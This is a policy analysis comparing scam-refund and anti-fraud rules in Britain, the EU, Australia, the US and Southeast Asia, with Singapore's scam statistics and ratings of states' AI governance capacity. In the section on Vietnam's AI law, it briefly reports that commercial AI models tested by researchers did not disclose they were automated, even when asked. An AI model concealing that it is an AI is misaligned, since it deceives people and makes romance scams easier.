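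The Australian Government has designated banking, telecommunications and "key digital platforms" as the first sectors. The designation took effect on 23 May 2026, according to HSF Kramer (2026). Bright Law's *Mandatory scams prevention requirement for banks, telcos and digital platforms* describes a 2025 draft that listed social media, instant messaging and internet search as the platforms to cover.

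In Australia, designated firms must govern their anti-scam work, prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams, and respond to victims. Most of these duties begin on 31 March 2027, with more to follow by the end of that year, according to the *Scams Prevention Framework* page from ASIC, the country's financial markets regulator. Firms had to join the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, a free dispute resolution service, by 1 September 2026, so victims have a place to complain before most of the duties begin.

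The penalties are much heavier than Singapore's, and because they can be based on turnover, even Meta would find them hard to ignore. When parliament passed the law, the maximum for the most serious breaches was the greatest of about A$52.7 million, three times the benefit the firm gained, and 30% of its turnover during the breach.

The Australian government has not yet decided how firms will divide the compensation. One proposal is to pay automatically for losses below A$3,000, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). That would suit purchase scams, which are common but involve small losses. In Britain, the average loss in a purchase scam was about £690 in the first half of 2026, well under the proposed Australian limit.

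Larger claims are harder to settle. Galvin and Kiley, lawyers at the firm HWL Ebsworth, expect victims to ask their bank for the money without helping it identify the other companies involved. Someone who lost A$40,000 after clicking on an advertisement and then taking a phone call may not remember which site showed the advertisement. The bank might then pay the platform's share, or spend more on establishing who was at fault than that share was worth. Singapore avoids this problem by considering the bank's liability first and leaving platforms out, but it compensates far fewer people.

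### The United States

American law strongly protects bank customers when a thief makes the payment. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a customer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the theft generally loses no more than US$50. This limit applies even if a fraudster tricked the customer into revealing the password.

The Act doesn't protect people who send the money themselves, and it doesn't cover most wire transfers, which people use for large payments. Banks in the Zelle payment network have refunded some victims of impostors since 2023 under the network's own rules. A 2024 bill, the Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, would have extended refunds to payments that customers were tricked into making and split the cost between the sending and receiving banks, much as Britain does. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

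The US Treasury addressed deepfakes ten months before Singapore's central bank published its advice. Its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, issued an alert on 13 November 2024 after receiving more reports of criminals using AI-made identities (FinCEN, 2024). Fraudsters were using the fakes to get past identity checks and open accounts for moving money, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2024).

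FinCEN's alert added no new duty to check for deepfakes, but it asked banks to include a set phrase in any suspicious activity report involving them. The phrase lets the Treasury search for and count such cases, which Singapore's police have no way to do. The count would still miss deepfakes that banks failed to notice.

The United States uses criminal charges, seizures and sanctions against the organisers, as it did with Prince Group and Huione. In November 2025 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Secret Service set up a Scam Center Strike Force to investigate the compounds and their leaders. At its launch, officials said they had already seized about US$400 million in cryptocurrency. Victims can apply for a share of money the government confiscates, but they must show they lost money to the same scheme, and the process can take years.

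Bills introduced in the US Congress in 2025 focus more on AI than on refunds. The Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act would create a task force on AI in finance. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act would raise penalties for fraud committed with AI, but heavier sentences would do little to deter organisers whom American police cannot arrest. Any of these bills that do not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### The S$4.9 million Zoom fraud under each system

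How much the man who lent money to a fake prime minister would have recovered elsewhere depends on his circumstances and how he paid. This comparison assumes that he lived in the country concerned and made ordinary transfers in local currency from his personal account to a company's account at another bank there. It also assumes that he reported the fraud as soon as he discovered it, that he had ignored no specific warning from his bank, and that nobody managed to freeze the money.

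| System | What he recovers | Who pays | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Up to £85,000, about 3% of the loss | His bank, which gets half back from the receiving bank | The cap applies to the whole claim |
| EU, in 2026 | Nothing | Nobody | He authorised the payments |
| EU, under the new rules | Nothing, or everything | A bank that ignored justified suspicion of fraud | Nobody impersonated his own bank |
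| Australia, from 31 March 2027 | Nothing, unless a designated firm broke its duties | The firms at fault | Compensation depends on a breach |
| United States | Nothing | Nobody | He authorised the payments |

In Britain, he would still lose about 97% of the S$4.9 million (roughly £2.8 million). Splitting the money into several payments would not help, because the cap applies to the whole claim. He would have no right to a refund if the company's account had been abroad, or if he had paid from the account of a medium-sized business. He could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service that his bank had missed obvious signs of fraud, and the ombudsman could award more than the cap.

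The cap covers more than 99% of reimbursable claims and more than 95% of their value, so it is not a serious problem for most British victims. It does not cover the unusual case in which fraudsters pick a wealthy target and stage a meeting to deceive them.

The new EU rules could give him the best outcome or one of the worst. The fraudsters on the call posed as central bank staff, among others, but not as staff of his own bank, so the impersonation right would not help him. But if three other banks had already told the receiving bank that the company's account was collecting stolen money, and it still credited his payments, it would probably have breached its duty to return them. He should then bear none of the loss. A court would have to decide whether those warnings were clear enough.

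In Australia, he would have to ask whether WhatsApp, his phone company and the two banks had all done what the law required. The 2025 draft's instant messaging category would cover WhatsApp, but it is less clear whether it would cover Zoom. The complaints authority's usual compensation limits are far below his loss, so he might have to sue.

None of the four systems would return most of the victim's money unless he could show that a company had failed. Singapore gives him no right to a refund either, but its police could have restricted his accounts if a relative had warned them between the first transfer and the last. A British bank that suspected fraud could have held a payment for up to four business days before having to refuse it or let it through.

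### Compared with Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand

The table shows the rules in December 2026, including those that countries have adopted but not yet applied.

| System | Who pays a deceived customer | Who can block a payment | What platforms must do | Is AI named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Both banks, up to £85,000 | Banks, for up to four business days | Reduce and remove illegal content, including fraud | No |
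| EU | The customer's bank, if the fraudster posed as that bank (from about 2028) | Banks, which must suspend suspicious payments (from about 2028) | Remove fraud once notified; later, repay banks if they do not | Yes, in the AI Act's rules on labelling |
| Australia | Firms that broke their duties (from 2027) | Banks, with legal protection for temporary blocks | Prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams (from 2027) | No |
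| United States | Nobody, in most cases | Banks, under their contracts; courts can order seizures | No general federal duty to remove scams | Only in the Treasury's alert and in bills |
| Singapore | Nobody; phishing victims may have a claim on a bank or phone company | Police, who can restrict a victim's accounts for about six months; banks can hold some large withdrawals | Remove impostors, check advertisers, warn users | Only in advice and guidelines for banks |
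| Malaysia | Usually nobody; e-wallet providers that skipped required measures may have to | Banks; police can extend a freeze | Reduce the risk of harmful content, including fraud | No |
| Thailand | Banks, phone companies and platforms that cannot prove they met their standards | Banks, then police | Act on complaints within 24 hours; may share losses | No |

Western rules are not always stricter than Southeast Asian ones. Police in Singapore can issue restriction orders without a judge, and police in the four Western systems have no comparable routine power. A similar proposal in the United States or Britain would face the objections raised in Singapore's parliament, and those objections would probably have more support.

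Thailand made platforms potentially liable for victims' losses in April 2025. The EU's equivalent rule will not apply until about 2028, and it will cover only platforms that ignored a notice of fraudulent content. Singapore's check on financial advertisers will also take effect well before the EU's, on 31 January 2027. However, Thai victims may have to go to court to recover their losses, while British victims usually get an answer from their bank within a week.

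Western law gives more protection to people whose accounts are broken into. Banks in Britain, the EU and the United States generally have to refund an unauthorised payment even if they did nothing wrong, unless the customer was seriously at fault. Under Singapore's framework, the customer has a claim only if the bank or phone company broke a listed duty. This difference affects more people than the rules on platforms, because it covers all kinds of stolen cards and passwords.

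Singapore puts more effort into blocking scam payments, which somewhat restricts personal freedom, while Britain puts more into refunding victims. British banks spread the cost of refunds across their customers, including those who never fall for a scam.

Singapore and Australia both tie compensation to a firm's duties, but this does not show that one government copied the other, since both were consulting on their plans at about the same time, in late 2023. Google helped to spread the practice of checking financial advertisers. In 2021 it began requiring those in Britain to prove that the regulator had authorised them, and it extended the check to Singapore and Australia the following year. At least one large platform therefore already knew how to carry out such checks when governments wrote them into their rules.

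## Are the measures working?

Singapore has introduced more anti-scam measures than its neighbours and publishes more detailed figures, so it is the best place to check whether such measures work. The table uses totals from the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* and the force's brief for the first half of 2026.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
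|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam cases | 51,501 | 37,308 | -27.6% | 19,644 | 16,821 | -14.4% |
| Losses | S$1,112.4 million | S$913.1 million | -17.9% | S$500.2 million | S$410.6 million | -17.9% |

Victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of cases in the first half of 2026, up from 78.8% a year earlier. The number of such cases fell from about 15,500 to 13,600, but their share rose because other cases, mostly unauthorised transactions, fell faster.

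### How solid is the fall in losses?

Police revise their loss figures as they reclassify cases, and recent revisions have been upward. They raised the figure for the first half of 2025 from S$456.4 million to S$500.2 million (Chua, *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026*, 2026). They had already raised the figure for the first half of 2024 from S$385.6 million to S$522.4 million (The Star, *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025*, 2025).

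The 17.9% fall in the first half of 2026 therefore comes from comparing a revised figure with a new one. The fall is 10% if both figures are taken as police first published them. If police later revise the 2026 figure by as much as they revised the 2024 one, the fall will become a rise of 11%. The revision changed the case count for early 2025 by only 21, so the 14.4% fall in cases is more reliable.

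How far losses have fallen also depends on the starting point. In the first half of 2024, 99 malware cases cost victims S$125.4 million, or about S$1.3 million each, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025). One or a few very large thefts probably account for most of that. Losses excluding malware were S$397 million in that half-year and rose in the first half of 2025. The S$410.6 million lost in early 2026, which includes malware, is close to that S$397 million. Singapore had about 37% fewer cases than two years earlier, but the average victim lost more.

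Most of the recent improvement also came before 2026. Subtracting the first half of 2025 from the full year leaves about 17,700 cases and S$413 million in losses for July to December, nearly the same as in the first half of 2026. The annual total predates the revised half-year figure, so losses in late 2025 may have been somewhat higher.

### Company payments and stolen passwords

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a supplier or an executive to divert a company's payment. Singapore's losses to it rose from S$19.5 million in the first half of 2025 to S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026. Excluding this type of fraud, the country's total losses fell 26.5%, from S$480.7 million to S$353.3 million.

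Police now list digital manipulation among the methods used in these frauds and describe a version much like the Zoom call with the fake prime minister. But they do not report how many of the 262 cases in early 2026 involved manipulated media, so the figures cannot show that deepfakes caused the rise.

Losses of this kind vary widely from year to year. They fell from S$88.5 million in 2024 to S$35.3 million in 2025, although the number of cases rose slightly. In July 2024, fraudsters took US$42.3 million from one commodity firm in Singapore, which would be well over half of that year's total. Police later recovered most of the money. A few large cases may have inflated the 2026 figure too, but they cannot fully explain it, because the number of cases also rose by 68%.

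Phishing losses, by contrast, fell from S$30.0 million to S$9.6 million, while cases fell only from 3,772 to 3,104. The average loss dropped from about S$8,000 to S$3,100, as one would expect if cooling-off periods and blocks on draining accounts were limiting how much thieves could take after stealing a password.

Criminals may have turned to companies because personal accounts had become harder to empty. Singapore's hold on large withdrawals covers personal accounts, while a finance director can legitimately send millions. However, phishing and impersonating executives require different skills, so the two trends may be unrelated. Police could look for a link by checking whether the same mule accounts received money from both types of fraud.

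### Too many measures at once

Singapore introduced its main measures within months of each other. Each should affect a different part of the figures first.

| Start | Measure | Where an effect should appear first |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Restriction orders on victims' accounts | Further payments by people whom police have warned |
| September 2025 | First directive to Meta | Fake officials on Facebook |
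| October 2025 | Restrictions on mules; holds on large withdrawals | Supply of mule accounts; the largest personal losses |
| November 2025 | Directives to Apple and Google | Messages posing as government agencies |
| December 2025 | Caning | Willingness to act as a mule |
| February 2026 | Limit on SIM cards | Scams that use local phone numbers |
| March 2026 | Simulated scam calls for the public | Fake-official phone calls |

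Some of these measures were too small to affect the national totals. Police had issued only 18 restriction orders by the end of June 2026, and about 5,000 people had taken part in the simulated calls. The evidence for the holds on withdrawals is stronger, since cases with losses of at least S$100,000 fell by 24.5%, faster than cases overall. But the restrictions on money mules began in the same month and could have had the same effect.

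Scams that began with a phone call fell from 3,206 to 1,631, which is more than half of the total fall in cases. Phone companies blocked over 70 million potential scam calls in the first half of 2026, compared with more than 260 million in the whole of 2025. If their filters did not get worse, scammers were making fewer calls. The Singapore Police Force sees a shift from phone lines to online platforms, which would mean that part of the improvement comes from scammers changing their methods.

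Cambodia's campaign against scam compounds, which began in July 2025, may also have helped, because gangs make fewer calls to Singapore while they are moving their workers.

### Caning

Parliament passed the caning law on 4 November 2025, and it took effect on 30 December. Scammers, and members and recruiters of scam gangs, must receive 6 to 24 strokes. Courts may order up to 12 strokes for mules who hand over accounts, launder money, or supply SIM cards or Singpass login details.

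By August 2026, offenders sentenced to caning had received one to three strokes and an average prison sentence of 26 months. Scammers face a minimum of six strokes, so the courts have apparently imposed caning only on mules so far. Police have not published how many people have been sentenced to caning.

There is little sign yet that Singapore's caning penalty is deterring mules or scammers. Police investigated more than 2,900 suspected mules and scammers in the first half of 2026, down from more than 3,500 a year before. This fall of about 17% is close to the fall in scam cases, so mules do not seem to have become scarcer relative to the number of scams. This is a rough measure, because the number of investigations also depends on how many officers police assign to them. Singapore cannot cane organisers who are abroad, and it does not cane women or men over 50, whom gangs could recruit instead.

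### The Facebook comparison

The directive to Meta is easier to test because it applied to one service. Scams that began on Facebook fell by 35.9%, from about 3,180 to 2,040. Those that began on TikTok, which had received no directive, fell by 16.2%, and those on Instagram, which Meta also owns but the directive did not cover, fell by 10.3%. If Facebook had followed TikTok's trend, it would have had roughly 600 more cases, so a reasonable first estimate is that the directive and any other measures Meta took on Facebook at the time prevented about that many.

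However, Facebook's figures were already improving. Cases on Facebook and its related services fell by 39.6% in 2025, though the directive applied only to the last three months of that year. Cases on Instagram fell by 44.9% that year without a directive. Meta had begun checking advertisers' identity documents by mid-2025, and codes of practice had covered its services since June 2024, so these earlier measures may explain much of the decline.

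The 35.9% also covers every kind of scam, including fake shops and fake jobs, while the first directive concerned only impersonation of senior officials. The Ministry of Home Affairs saw these impersonation scams increase on Facebook between June 2024 and June 2025. It said they fell after the directive but gave no figures for the decline. This reversal is better evidence that the directive worked than the overall fall is, and it would be stronger if police published the count. But scammers then began impersonating other people, so the directive probably helped victims less than the fall suggests.

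Scammers who left Facebook may have moved to other platforms. Cases on the marketplace Carousell rose by 227, or 17.1%, though many of these involved Pokémon cards and may be unrelated to Facebook. If some scammers moved to TikTok, its cases fell less than they otherwise would have, so comparing the two platforms exaggerates what the directive achieved.

The police see the fall in cases on designated services as proof that safeguards on platforms matter, but those cases fell by 14.1% in the first half of 2026, almost exactly as much as cases overall. In 2025 they fell by 36.5%, compared with 27.6% overall.

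Most duties under the new codes begin on 31 January 2027 for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, so TikTok will no longer serve as a comparison. Starting the rules on one platform six months before the others would have given the government a much better test of their effect, but it would have left some users less protected in the meantime.

### When "recovered" money lowers the loss

Police recovered S$97.7 million in the first half of 2026, up from S$56.7 million a year earlier. This money has been frozen but not returned to victims.

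In their annual brief, police subtract the S$140.5 million recovered in 2025 from losses of S$913.1 million, which leaves S$772.6 million. The smaller figure is what victims ultimately lost only if all the frozen money went back to its owners, so the final loss lies somewhere between the net and original figures.

The rise in frozen money is still encouraging, because money must be frozen before it can be returned. The rise may reflect faster tracing, but it may also reflect the growth in business email compromise, which companies tend to discover sooner than victims discover a fake investment.

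### Malaysia: more cases, smaller losses

Malaysian police recorded 66,204 online fraud cases in 2025, up 87% from 35,368 in 2024, and losses rose from RM1.57 billion to RM2.97 billion (Bernama, 2026). The increase in cases could mean that fraud has grown or that more victims are reporting it. The National Scam Response Centre had received 363,817 calls since its launch, which led to just over 70,000 police reports, or about one for every five calls (The Vibes, *Over RM1b lost to online scams*, 2026). A small rise in the share of callers who file a report would therefore noticeably raise the number of cases.

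The government strengthened the centre in 2025, and The Star's *RM1.12bil in losses to online scam in first half of 2025* (2025) reported plans for it to work around the clock. But a better hotline would probably bring in many people with small losses who might not have bothered to report before. That should have lowered the average loss, but it stayed at about RM45,000 per case. Much of the 2025 increase was therefore probably real.

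The pattern in Malaysia changed in 2026, when average monthly cases rose by about 7% from the 2025 level while average monthly losses fell by about 27%. Police recorded 56,802 cases and losses of RM1.56 billion from January to October 2026, according to Malaysiakini (2026). The Sun Malaysia's *Online fraud cases rise in Malaysia with RM1.9 billion losses* (2025) gives 47,854 cases and losses of RM1.919 billion up to September 2025.

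A rise in reported cases alongside a fall in losses is more hopeful than a fall in both, which could mean that victims had stopped reporting. Better reporting can only add to recorded losses, so Malaysian victims probably did lose less in 2026, unless police later revise the figure upward, as Singapore's police have done. The home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, said that the response centre received 30,000 calls in October and credited this partly to greater public awareness.

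Malaysia's official figures are not always consistent. AsiaOne's *Malaysians lost nearly $2.3b to online scams since 2023* (2026) reports the home ministry's total of RM7.33 billion since January 2023, which leaves about RM1.23 billion for 2023. The digital ministry had said that losses in 2024 were 2.53% higher than in 2023, which would put the 2023 figure at RM1.54 billion. The Vibes' *Malaysia hit with over 67,000 online crime cases in 11 months* (2025) gives 67,735 "online crime" cases for January to November 2025, more than the number of "online fraud" cases for the whole year, presumably because "online crime" is a wider category.

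### Why the countries cannot be ranked

The other countries publish figures that are harder to turn into trends.

| Country | Latest trend | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Cases down 14.4%, losses down 17.9% (first half of 2026) | Police cases, with later revisions |
| Malaysia | Monthly cases up about 7%, losses down about 27% (2026) | Police cases of online fraud |
| Indonesia | Daily reports up about 40% since August 2025 | Reports to the anti-scam centre from victims and financial firms |
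| Thailand | No direct trend, because the total is cumulative | Complaints to the police website since March 2022 |
| Philippines | Complaints roughly tripled between 2023 and 2024 | Complaints to one government cybercrime centre |
| Vietnam | Accounts receiving illicit funds down 52% since the face-match rule of July 2024 | Information from banks |

Indonesia's centre received about 840 reports a day up to mid-August 2025 and about 1,170 a day from then until late October 2026. It opened only in November 2024, so reports would probably rise as people heard of it, even if fraud stayed level. The same applies to the Philippine centre, which received about 10,000 complaints in 2024. Thailand's figure is a running total, so seeing the trend requires subtracting earlier totals from later ones.

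Vietnam's figures cover the number of accounts that receive stolen money, not how much victims lost. That number could fall because gangs were putting more money through each account or using cryptocurrency. The country's National Cybersecurity Association estimated losses of 18.9 trillion dong (about US$740 million) in 2024, based on a survey rather than police reports.

Ranking countries by losses per person would be misleading. Singapore's losses in 2025 come to about S$150 per resident and Malaysia's to about S$27, which would make Singapore look more than five times as badly affected. But Singaporeans have more money to lose, and the two police forces define and revise their cases differently. Singapore's victims may also be more willing to report, because the police and banks there have a better record of freezing money in time. A country would move up such a ranking by making reporting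 easier and down it by ignoring victims. A survey that asked a large enough random sample in each country the same questions would avoid this problem.

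## What do these responses show about AI governance capacity?

The region's governments are easier to compare by what they can do than by fraud totals, which cannot be used to rank them. A state's AI governance capacity is its ability to shape how people and companies use AI within its borders. The fraud record provides evidence on six parts of this capacity: legal authority, information about how people use AI, technical staff, bargaining strength with foreign companies, coordination between agencies, and cooperation across borders.

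### Five countries compared

The ratings in the table are rough judgements based on what each state had done about fraud by December 2026. A high rating means that a state can do a lot, not that it uses its power well.

| | Singapore | Malaysia | Indonesia | Vietnam | Cambodia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Strong: police can give orders to banks and platforms | Medium: licenses large platforms, but its online safety law excludes private messages | Medium: can block most services, but has no data protection authority | Strong: made banks match customers' faces for larger transfers | Medium: its 2026 scam law allows life sentences, but it had no data protection law in 2025 |
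| Information about AI use | Weak: police keep no count | Weak: incident reporting exists only in a draft bill | Weak: the anti-scam centre counts reports and money, not AI use | Weak: figures cover accounts, not methods | Weak: deported workers who knew the gangs' methods |
| Technical staff | Strong: government engineers build tools that find scam websites | Medium: automated much of its tracing of stolen money | Medium: handles over 1,000 reports a day, but returns little money | Medium: oversaw biometric checks on over 100 million records | Weak: closed mainly banks that the United States had already named |
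| Bargaining strength | Medium: Meta acted on police orders, but the market is small | Medium: kept Grok blocked until X promised changes | Medium: also blocked Grok, but faces American pressure over its AI rules | Strong: Facebook gave way when its local servers went offline | Weak: its banks depend on access to dollars |
| Coordination between agencies | Strong: police and bank staff share an office | Medium: its scam centre joins up agencies that keep separate powers | Medium: linked its scam centre to police complaints only in 2026 | Medium: banks share warnings, but police also oversee data protection | Weak: approved new casinos linked to compounds during its own raids |
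| Cooperation across borders | Strong: leads a 14-member police network | Medium: joined a ten-country operation in 2026 | Medium: joined that operation, but lacks rules for sending fraud data abroad | Weak: took no part in the operation | Weak: helps case by case |

All five countries are weak on information, including the one with the most money and the best anti-scam data. Any of their central banks could ask banks to flag deepfakes in their reports, as the US Treasury does, so the gap probably reflects priorities more than ability.

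Differences in technical skill are larger. Singapore's government runs a machine-learning system called SATIS, which had detected and blocked 50,000 scam-related websites by September 2024, according to Manantan. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI use in Indonesia's criminal justice system* found no reported case of an Indonesian prosecutor using AI as of July 2026, although the attorney general's office endorses AI in its plans. Prosecutors can convict a fraudster without using AI, but they may need someone who can explain to a judge how a synthetic face passed a liveness test.

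Much of the region's expertise is in private companies. Manantan reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry has almost 250,000 people working alongside AI for financial firms such as JPMorganChase and HSBC, and is testing AI agents for fraud detection. Regulators have to compete with these employers for staff or borrow from them, as Singapore's police do by bringing bank employees into their anti-scam centre.

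Vietnam is the only one of the five rated strong on bargaining, but the concession it won from Facebook concerned political posts and did not help fraud victims.

### Vietnam's AI law and its labels

Vietnam is also the only one of the five with a general AI law in force. The National Assembly passed it on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam's new Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as risk-based, so duties are heavier for systems that could do more harm. Decree 142, in force since 1 May, added the first detailed rules. However, the government had not published its list of high-risk systems as of early June, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). The decree also covers foreign companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

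Vietnam's AI law requires any AI system that interacts with people to tell them clearly that it is automated, according to CADE's *Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence enters into force*. This duty is directly relevant to romance scams. None of the commercial models that Gressel and colleagues tested disclosed this, even when asked. Vietnam's science ministry could repeat the test in Vietnamese in an afternoon and raise the results with the developers.

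The other duty is to label realistic content that could mislead people about whether someone really appeared or spoke, or whether an event happened as shown, according to CADE's *Vietnam to require labels for realistic AI-generated content*. People must be able to see the label before or while they view the content. Those who make the content must supply the information for the label, and those who publish it must make sure the label appears, according to Digital Watch's *Vietnam introduces mandatory labels for AI-generated content*. A separate decree has required news organisations to label such content since 1 July, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam requires media to label potentially misleading AI-generated content from July* (2026).

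If a gang makes an advertisement in which a famous businessman appears to recommend a fake fund, Vietnam's labelling rule only gives prosecutors one more charge against people they have not caught. The rule may matter more for companies. According to Tech Policy Press' *Vietnam's new AI law balances innovation push with tight state control*, an AI developer, provider or deployer that fails to label such a deepfake properly would also be liable. The rule fits a fake video call less well, because the gang shows it to one victim and never publishes it.

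It is unclear whether Vietnam has used the AI law against any fraud. Police and prosecutors have little need for it because the Cybersecurity Law already prohibited scams. Existing AI systems also have 12 to 18 months to comply, so for many the duties will start only between March and September 2027. Deepfakes have already featured in a political case. In December 2025 a court sentenced Le Trung Khoa, a journalist in Berlin, to 17 years in prison in his absence for content opposing the state. Tech Policy Press reports that the indictment cited deepfakes of Communist Party and government leaders.

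### Drafts in Malaysia and Indonesia

Malaysia's AI Governance Bill was not yet before parliament in December 2026. The Star's *Gobind* (2026) reported in October that the government expected to introduce it in early 2027, with stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight for high-risk systems. The Star's *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind* (2026) reports that the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, has described the bill as a preventive layer on top of existing laws. Police and prosecutors must rely on those laws until the bill passes.

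Two parts of Malaysia's planned AI governance bill could help against fraud. Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti* reports that the bill will focus on identity impersonation and on false information whose source is hard to hold accountable. Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026) adds that it will create a system for reporting AI incidents so the government can analyse patterns of risk. If banks had to report each synthetic face they caught, Malaysia could have the region's first official count of them.

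That depends on where the reports go. Gobind was answering concerns in parliament about chatbots and children, so he said his ministry would coordinate with the health ministry and the ministry for women and families. For fraud, the digital ministry would also need a link to the central bank and the National Scam Response Centre, which already hold the payment records.

Indonesia has repeatedly missed its own target dates for AI regulation. In October 2025 the government postponed its first comprehensive AI regulation to early 2026 (Juwita, 2025, *AI rules pushed to 2026 as Indonesian government charts next move*). By late June 2026 the communications ministry had sent the State Secretariat two draft presidential regulations, one on AI ethics and one setting out a roadmap for 2026 to 2029 (Juwita, 2026, *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch*). A month later the text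 was waiting for the president's approval (MLex, 2026, *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork*). On 20 October the government was still preparing both regulations (Wicaksono, 2026, *Indonesia Siapkan Aturan Etika AI dan Peta Jalan Nasional*).

Indonesia's AI roadmap is mostly about growth. Widianto (2026) reports in *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programs* that it sets out how ministries and regional governments should adopt AI, especially in the president's priority programmes. Kurniawan (2026) reports that officials also want human oversight and heavier obligations for higher-risk uses. The Jakarta Post's editorial board argued in *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) that executive orders and decrees are not enough for a technology this consequential.

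An Indonesian AI law is further away. In November, Dave Laksono, deputy chair of a parliamentary commission, asked colleagues to put an AI bill on the 2027 legislative programme (Putra, 2026, *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*). The chair of the body that sets the programme replied that the bill could go on the short-term list only if the required academic paper was ready. Laksono said that Indonesia was falling behind Malaysia and Singapore, although Malaysia was still drafting its bill and Singapore has no general AI law. Singapore's lead comes from its powers over banks, phone companies and platforms. For Indonesian fraud victims, the lack of a data protection authority probably matters more than the delay in AI rules.

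American companies have taken an interest in Indonesia's rules, and Juwita describes the government as under pressure from them. The US Chamber of Commerce recently led an AI mission to the region. Writing for the Chamber, Abel Torres presents the rules as a test of Indonesia's bid to join the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and of its appeal to foreign investors. Investors may well want clear rules, as Torres says, but companies can also use his argument to resist costly ones, such as a duty to report accounts that fraudsters use.

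### ASEAN's voluntary guides

ASEAN published its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024 and an expanded guide on generative AI in January 2025. The first sets out principles such as transparency, fairness and accountability for organisations that develop or use AI, and it lists deepfakes, impersonation and fraud among the risks of generative AI. Recommendations in the second include reporting incidents and marking where content came from. Both guides are voluntary, so police cannot enforce them.

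The guides may still influence national laws. Malaysia's plans now include incident reporting and Vietnam's rules include labelling, although the European Union's AI Act is at least as likely a model for both.

### Can a state govern AI that it does not build?

One view is that a state without AI companies can still govern AI-enabled fraud by regulating the companies the fraud has to pass through. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the general argument, though not specifically about Southeast Asia. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so they conclude that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, for example in email filters. If they are right, a state without AI companies is at little disadvantage, because it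 already licenses the banks and phone companies where many of those defences would go.

Singapore is the obvious example of strong governance capacity, since phishing losses and the impersonation of officials on Facebook have both fallen there. But it is a small, rich country with only a few large banks and phone companies to supervise.

Vietnam is a harder test because it has about 100 million people and a much lower average income. Its banks still adopted the compulsory face match, which suggests that a country can enforce such a rule without being wealthy if it has a reliable identity database and a central bank that banks must obey.

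This approach works worst when victims send the money themselves. Even so, fraud is an unusually favourable test of it, because stolen money usually has to pass through a licensed company. Malaysia's minister is also worried about children who become emotionally dependent on chatbots. In such cases there may be no payment to block and no bank to instruct, so success against fraud does not show that the approach would work there.

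### Dependence on foreign developers

Manantan, a researcher at La Trobe University in Australia, focuses more on the AI companies. He wants governments to require identity checks on anyone who connects software to a model, and to make developers regularly disclose how much scam activity they detect. He points out that developers are becoming less transparent. Their average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an accord against online scams in March 2026, but he doubts that such promises mean much unless someone can measure what the companies do.

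There is good evidence that Southeast Asian regulators depend on technology companies. OpenAI's reports on Cambodian scam accounts contain information that no police force in the region could have collected alone, and OpenAI decides what to publish. Myanmar's scam compounds stayed online through Starlink until SpaceX chose to disable the devices. In October, Indonesia's ministry could only urge platforms to be more open about their use of AI, according to Antara News' *Indonesia urges platforms to disclose AI, algorithm practices* (2026).

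The lack of data on how often fraud involves AI is only limited evidence that regulators depend on foreign companies. AI developers could supply some of the data, but police could also collect some themselves by asking victims about deepfakes.

The United States is home to most of the leading AI developers, but Americans still lose billions of dollars to scam operations based in Southeast Asia. Hosting the developers has not been enough to stop the fraud. It does mean that Congress could require them to report suspicious accounts and courts could enforce the duty, an option Indonesia lacks.

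### Corruption and weak institutions

A third explanation is that compounds survive because officials protect them, as Loughlin's account of Cambodia suggests. On this view, an AI law or a better deepfake detector would change little, because a walled site with hundreds of captive workers is already easy to find.

Cambodia's recent record suggests that political will limited enforcement more than capacity did. A government that could raid hundreds of sites in just over a year could presumably have raided many of them in 2022. The difference was pressure, both at home and from the United States and China. Similarly, the Philippines banned offshore gaming after a change of president.

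The explanation works less well for the victims' side. Singapore has little corruption and capable agencies, yet people there still lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year to scams. Indonesia's lack of a data protection authority is a sign of weak institutions, but the evidence so far points to slow drafting and approval rather than bribery. Manantan combines two of the explanations. Besides the AI companies, he blames legal differences, uneven technical capacity and "divergent political will" for poor cooperation between states.

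Automation could make corruption matter less, because a gang with fewer workers would need fewer officials to look away. Developers' decisions about who can use their models would then matter more. For now, there is a strong case that corruption is the main reason Cambodia became a base for these gangs.

### Does outside help build capacity?

Training is easy to offer but hard to evaluate. Eco-Business' *Asean private sector seeks stronger AI upskilling amid surge in scams* describes an ASEAN Foundation programme that offers free AI training to small businesses. It aims to enrol about 17,500 firms in the Philippines over two years and up to 3,000 in Singapore. These targets only cover enrolment, and a firm that takes the training could still pay a fake invoice. The organisers could test whether the training works by training half of the applicants first, sending all of them a harmless imitation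 scam six months later, and comparing how many in each group fall for it.

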